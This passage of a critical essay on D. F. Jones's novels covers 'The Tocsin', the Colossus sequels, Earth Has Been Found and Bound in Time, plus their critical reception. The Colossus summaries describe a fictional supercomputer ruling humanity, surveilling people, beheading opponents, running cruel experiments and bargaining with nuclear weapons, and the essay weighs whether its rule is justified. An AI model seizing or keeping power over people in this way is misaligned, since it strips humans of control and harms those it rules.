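The magazine's introduction blames human "apathy and selfishness", and the narrator makes the same charge. But the narrator also compares the chain of events to a winning bet on ten horse races, and says a warning could have achieved very little once the weather turned. Better locust control might have prevented the disaster. The people at Ciampino and on the airliner would have survived with better communications, but the city probably would not.

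### Naval knowledge in "The Tocsin"

Jones's knowledge of the navy matters most in "The Tocsin" (1970), because the characters solve much of the mystery through naval routine. Geoff Lewis, an amateur diver, finds the wreck of a destroyer, HMS *Demon*, off Cornwall and brings up its secret signal book from a locker on the bridge. A crew abandoning ship would normally throw this book overboard, and its covers are made of lead so that it sinks.

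Commander Maitland, an intelligence officer at Plymouth, reasons that if nobody had time to get rid of the book, the ship must have sunk very fast. *Demon* struck a mine just after midday, when the main messdeck would have been full of men eating dinner. The sinking killed 178 men, and searchers recovered only fifty-nine bodies. Many of the other 119 should still be aboard, but Lewis saw an empty, tidy messdeck and no weed or barnacles anywhere on the wreck. The ship also lies forty or fifty miles from its recorded position.

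Maitland already has a file, codenamed TOCSIN, on missing wrecks. It began when a frigate's crew tried to test their repaired sonar on a sunken U-boat that the navy regularly used for training, and found nothing in six hours. Technicians ashore could find no fault in the set, so two minehunters with finer equipment searched for two more days. Their crews began to doubt their own equipment and tested it on a sunken tanker nearby, but that had vanished as well. A full survey showed that all thirty-nine known wrecks within twenty miles of the Lizard, Cornwall's southern tip, had gone.

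As ships find the wrecks again, Maitland draws a line on a chart from each old position to the new one. The lines all lead away from a small area on land, about a mile from the Goonhilly radio station. To find another missing wreck, a ship need only search outwards along its line. Maitland later uses this rule to find a crashed helicopter that something has moved more than fifteen miles. The water around it is almost hot. On the next dive, a sailor sees a silver object like a giant fishbone sink into the sand and then a blinding blue light, and he dies without recovering.

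Brett Hargreaves, an American officer on exchange, believes that visitors from space are clearing metal from their landing sites and using radio stations near the sea as beacons. He tests the idea off Texas by sinking an old landing craft with a smoke candle and dye sealed in wax. Nearly six hours later the wax melts and the candle rises, so he knows that the craft is moving and where to look. Helicopters towing underwater cameras get one blurred photograph of the device responsible, and one of the helicopters explodes.

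The details are mostly convincing. *Demon* closely resembles the navy's real D-class destroyers of the early 1930s, but Jones gives the ship 4-inch guns instead of 4.7-inch ones. He also calls Goonhilly a radio telescope, although it was built to communicate with satellites. This mistake complicates his plot unnecessarily, because an officer has to explain how a receiver could act as a beacon, when the real station transmitted.

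The magazine credited the story's authentic background to Jones's wartime service, but the sonar-equipped minehunters, helicopters and underwater television belong to the navy of the 1960s. If he drew on his own experience, it was more likely from his later years in the reserve. He could also have learned a good deal from other officers, so the story does not establish what his own duties were.

The navies respond with secrecy, which hampers them badly. Hargreaves and Maitland can reach their heads of government but cannot get a police inspector to check reports of missing people. By the end the group has forty members, three of them Russian, and the objects are still on the seabed. The narrator then reveals the secret, arguing that the threat is too serious to leave to forty men.

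Jones returned to ships in *The Floating Zombie* (1975), about the seizure of a vessel called AT1. According to Hachette's description, AT1 is launched without a christening, which seamen think is right for "a ship with no soul". That remark and the title suggest an automated ship with few or no people aboard. No known account of the plot confirms this or explains who seizes the ship and how.

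## The Colossus sequels, the last novels and his critical standing

The first Colossus novel ends just as the machine takes power. Jones continued the story eight years later in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), which describes the machine's rule and how people overthrow it. *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) deals with the consequences.

### Five years into the machine's rule

By the start of *The Fall of Colossus*, the more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight has replaced the original and taken its name. War and poverty are gone. Instead of most sports, people watch the Sea War Game, in which replicas of First World War battleships fight each other.

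This book is set in the twenty-second century, though it takes place five years after the first novel, which is set in the 1990s or very soon after. Jones doesn't explain the jump. Dellinger's date for the whole trilogy is wrong for the first novel but fits the sequels. Cleo Markham, now Forbin's wife, is twenty-eight, though she was thirty-five in the first book and should be forty.

In *The Fall of Colossus*, peace comes with constant surveillance and a ban on art, according to Hachette New Zealand's description of the novel. Colossus's secret police behead its opponents. Colossus also runs experiments on human emotion, which it still does not understand. Dellinger describes one that tests whether an artist will give up his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does.

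A growing movement called the Sect worships Colossus as a god and treats "Father Forbin" as its apostle. A secret group called the Fellowship wants to destroy the machine. Forbin belongs to neither group. He despises the Sect, but he has accepted Colossus's rule and works as its Director of Staff.

Cleo has joined the Fellowship without telling him. On a secluded beach with their son, she receives a radio message from Mars offering help. The senders say they fear Colossus might extend its rule to their planet. Cleo returns the next day with Edward Blake, who leads the Fellowship and is in charge of the information that goes into Colossus. The Martians ask for a circuit diagram of an input terminal and a sample of what the staff feed into it.

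Blake gets the material to Cleo, but the Sect soon arrests her. Colossus sentences her to three months at an "Emotional Study Center" on Tahiti, in an experiment modelled on the legend of the Sabine women, whom Roman men abduct and force into marriage. Forbin changes sides only when Blake tells him what is happening to her. He travels in disguise to Newfoundland and then to New York, where the Martians transmit a mathematical problem he cannot understand. Blake enters it into Colossus, which begins to make mistakes in its speech. The machine tries to warn Forbin of a threat from space that it has been preparing to meet, but breaks down before it can finish.

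All the sabotage in the first novel failed because Colossus could watch anyone who went near the missiles. This attack works because Colossus cannot govern without taking in information, and a rebel controls what it receives. But the rebels repeat the builders' mistake of trusting something they cannot check, since Forbin and Blake run a calculation they cannot follow on the word of strangers.

Blake immediately tries to make himself ruler by threatening the world's capitals with the Sea War fleets. Then news arrives that two objects have left Mars orbit, followed by a radio message: "Forbin, we are coming. Do not restart Colossus."

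The fullest contemporary review is in The Alien Critic (1974), a magazine that Richard E. Geis wrote and published largely alone in Portland, Oregon. Geis thought Colossus's world better than the old one in many ways but "lousy" for the human spirit and for creativity. He found the American dialogue unbelievable and wrote that the Tahiti experiment would raise the eyebrows even of dedicated male chauvinists. He enjoyed the book anyway, which he attributed to having grown up on pulp magazines.

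### The Martians and the oxygen

The visitors in *Colossus and the Crab* are two black spheres that can change their size and shape. They turn out to be Phobos and Deimos, the living moons of Mars. They want half of the Earth's oxygen to shield them from radiation from the Crab Nebula. Taking it will kill nearly a quarter of humanity. Forbin protests, but Dellinger points out that the Martians' logic is as machine-like as Colossus's was.

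The scheme makes more sense for Mars than for the Earth. Half of our oxygen weighs about 600 trillion tonnes. Spread over Mars, it would put about four tonnes of gas above every square metre of ground, roughly two-fifths of what the Earth has, which would be a useful shield for anything on the surface. The danger is less believable, because the Crab Nebula is about 6,500 light years away, much too far for its radiation to kill anyone on either planet.

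The death toll looks too low. As in *Denver Is Missing*, halving the oxygen would leave people at sea level breathing as if they were higher in the mountains than any permanent town today.

Forbin cannot refuse. The Martians restart the parts of Colossus that manage society, and construction begins on a machine called the Collector. A five-minute test devastates part of England. Forbin and Blake secretly plan to get help by restarting the original Colossus, which is still inside its mountain in Colorado. This is the ruler that destroyed Los Angeles and that Forbin once swore he would never love.

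Blake's team gets into the mountain and wakes the old Colossus, but it studies the facts and supports the Martians. It argues that the Sun will one day swell and engulf the Earth but not Mars, and that people will then need Mars as a refuge.

Acting alone, Forbin takes command of the Sea War battleships at Portsmouth, which puts him out of contact with Blake. While he is at sea, Colossus tells Blake that there may be a solution both sides can accept. It also regains control of the nuclear weapons, so it can bargain with the Martians from strength. The Martians try to destroy the fleet with the Collector but underestimate the battleships' guns. Forbin destroys the Collector and dies in the attack.

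Colossus and the Martians then agree on a smaller collector that will take the oxygen slowly enough not to disrupt life on Earth. In return, people may move to Mars when the Sun expands. Colossus buries Forbin, who becomes a legend, and remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves.

The reviewer in Northern Rambler's *Colossus and the Crab by D. F. Jones* (2018) enjoyed the book but thought somebody should easily have come up with this solution earlier. The complaint is fair, since asking for instalments is an obvious reply to a ruinous demand. The reviewer also found Forbin's surrender odd and his later revolt out of character. A reader on Goodreads asks why the Martians don't produce their own oxygen, which is also a good question because Mars has a great deal of it locked up in rock and ice.

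### Do the sequels change the verdict on Colossus?

There is a good case that they do. Handing power to Colossus is a disaster in the first novel, but so is removing it in the second, because Colossus was right about Mars and the rebels, as Geis put it, "were dupes". The brief period of human freedom is not encouraging either, since Blake's first act is to threaten the world's capitals. By the end of the trilogy, Colossus has negotiated the peace and remains in place as a protector.

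The case against starts with Colossus's actions when no enemy is involved. Defending the Earth does not require the death of an artist or the captivity on Tahiti, and the machine is crueller in *The Fall of Colossus* than before. The guardian at the end is an older computer, not the Isle of Wight machine of that book, but nothing suggests that it is kinder. Its first decision in the third book is to let nearly a quarter of humanity die for a refuge that nobody will need for billions of years. The better terms come only after Forbin wrecks the Collector, although Colossus was already considering a compromise.

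On balance, the sequels show that people need Colossus to defend them against Mars, but not that it deserves to rule them. Almost any ruler would look better compared with invaders who want half of Earth's air. The ending also makes Colossus's guardianship temporary, at least in principle.

The sequels only partly fulfil the machine's prediction that Forbin would come "to respect and love me". He accepts its rule for five years, betrays it for his wife's sake, brings the older machine back because he has no other hope, and dies fighting a plan it had approved.

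### *Earth Has Been Found*

Jones's next novel is closer to horror. Dell published it in America in February 1979 as *Earth Has Been Found*, and Sidgwick & Jackson brought it out in Britain the same year as *Xeno*. Schlock Value's *Earth Has Been Found* (2014) puts the British edition first, but the month of that edition is uncertain, so it may have come second.

Aircraft vanish and reappear months later, thousands of miles away, with crews who think no time has passed. One is an airliner with about eighty people aboard, most of them from Abdera Hollow, a small town in New York State. The government claims that an experiment with space and time went wrong. It pays compensation and asks the town's doctor, Mark Freedman, to watch the passengers.

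Their first symptom is that they are healthier than before they left. They crave liver, then fall into a coma while a cyst grows to the size of a ping-pong ball. Tatyana Marinskiya, a Soviet cell specialist who has seen the same illness in Odessa, warns Freedman that a patient died when surgeons removed the cyst. If doctors leave it alone, it bursts and releases a larva about five millimetres long that shoots poison. Most of the American larvae escape. Everyone hopes they have died over the winter, but in spring they return as flying insects that kill people and drink their blood.

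The characters guess that unknown beings took the planes, and that these "Xenos" are to those beings what fleas are to us. A pest that only annoys one species could well kill another that has no defences against it. The threat is also hard to contain because months pass before anyone knows the carriers are infected, and by then the authorities have sent them home. Officials think they know how many insects they have to kill, until they learn that Xenos also breed in other animals. More missing planes then turn up, some from the Second World War.

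Schlock Value's reviewer thought the premise was good but badly handled. The reviewer disliked the narrator's constant sneering at the public and a long debate over whether the unknown beings are God, which gets Marinskiya blacklisted at home for contradicting communist doctrine. The reviewer thought the characters were the worst part and summed them up in a list that includes "Army guy", "Air Force guy" and "Woman". The epilogue, set in a ruined future where people worship the Xenos, includes a joke about how flat the characters are, but this did not improve the reviewer's opinion. Even so, the reviewer found the book easy to read and cinematic. The debate may have more purpose than the reviewer allows, since this is the second time in Jones's fiction that people worship something that is killing them.

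### *Bound in Time*

Bibliographies date Jones's last novel, *Bound in Time*, to either 1981 or 1982. The earliest known edition is a 1982 Granada paperback, which a contributor to 45worlds' *Bound In Time* page describes as a first printing and apparently the first edition. Author Wars' *Bound in Time* page agrees. Goodreads and an Italian catalogue give 1981, possibly from a copyright notice, but neither identifies an edition from that year. The best date is therefore 1982. Every biography dates Jones's death to 1981, so the book came out after he died.

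In *Bound in Time*, Mark Elver, a doctor with a terminal illness, agrees to be the first time traveller because he has little to lose. The project occupies shabby huts at the edge of a campus, with a notice on the door that begins "Go away." Elver travels about four centuries forward and first meets two children, according to the Internet Time Travel Database. Lume Books' page for the novel describes a future in which humanity has pushed too far, but doesn't explain what went wrong.

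No newspaper or magazine review of the novel has been found, and the publisher fills out its page for the book with praise for *Colossus*. On Goodreads, 78 of 99 readers gave the novel four or five stars, but these readers are a small, self-selected group.

### Critics and readers

Fifteen years before *Bound in Time*, Kirkus Reviews had welcomed Jones as a newcomer who wrote with precision and assurance. Later critics mostly admired his ideas more than his writing. Sales thought *Implosion* read like the work of a man with a good idea who wanted to show how clever he was at solving it, and did not consider it a masterwork.

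Reference works offer little judgement of Jones's novels. Sales noted in 2012 that the *SF Encyclopedia* summarised them but made no real comment on them. Dellinger's article on the trilogy is also almost entirely plot summary.

The most consistent complaint about Jones's novels is their treatment of women. Cleo sets the plot of *The Fall of Colossus* going, but then becomes a captive and the reason for Forbin's revolt. Northern Rambler was disappointed that she is barely mentioned in the third book, where Forbin's main female companions are two secretaries, one secretly in love with him and the other a devout member of the Sect. A reader on Goodreads objects that the trilogy's three women exist to "serve and adore Forbin". That is too harsh on Cleo, who joins the resistance long before her husband does. Marinskiya and Julia Bart of *Implosion* also think for themselves. But all three suffer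 for their independence, and the men around them decide their fates.

Critics paid most attention to Colossus. Of the thirteen reviews that Author Wars lists, six are of the first novel, four of *The Fall of Colossus*, one of *Colossus and the Crab* and two of *Earth Has Been Found* under its two titles. The list is incomplete; it omits the Kirkus review of *Implosion*.

The sequels sold respectably in America. *The Fall of Colossus* was a Science Fiction Book Club selection in June 1974, and the club reprinted it in 1976, according to Author Wars' *The Fall of Colossus*. *Colossus and the Crab*, published only in paperback, reached at least a fourth printing.

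Italian readers knew a different Jones. The catalogue of the Italian site Fantascienza lists five novels and a story, nearly all in Urania, a long-running science fiction series from the publisher Mondadori:

| Original | Italian title | Meaning | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Tocsin" | *Dossier Lucertola* | The Lizard file | 1971 |
| *The Floating Zombie* | *AT-1 non risponde* | AT-1 does not answer | 1977 |
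| *Xeno* | *Xeno, l'abominio che ci aspetta* | Xeno, the abomination that awaits us | 1981 |
| *Don't Pick the Flowers* | *Crociera nella catastrofe* | Cruise into catastrophe | 1982 |
| *Bound in Time* | *Sarà un futuro d'inferno* | It will be a hell of a future | 1983 |
| *Colossus* | *Colossus* | | 1984 (latest of three editions) |

The six Italian editions include neither Colossus sequel, so in Italy Jones was mainly a writer of disaster novels. Four of the six date from 1981 to 1984, around and after his death. Mondadori had to pay for each translation, so its decision to keep buying them is good evidence that the earlier ones had found readers. His work also appeared in German, Dutch and Portuguese.

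The recent British reissues are weaker evidence, because an e-book costs little to produce. Mark Yon, reviewing the first novel for SFFWorld, was pleased to get the whole trilogy for a few pounds from Venture Press in 2015, when second-hand copies were expensive. Gateway, a Hachette imprint, has since reissued the other novels, including *Bound in Time* in 2019. In its author note, on Lume Books' *Colossus and the Crab*, Venture Press describes his subject as the battle between man and machine. That fits the trilogy, and perhaps *The Floating Zombie*, but his other four novels are about a drug, a gas leak, a parasite and a journey through time.
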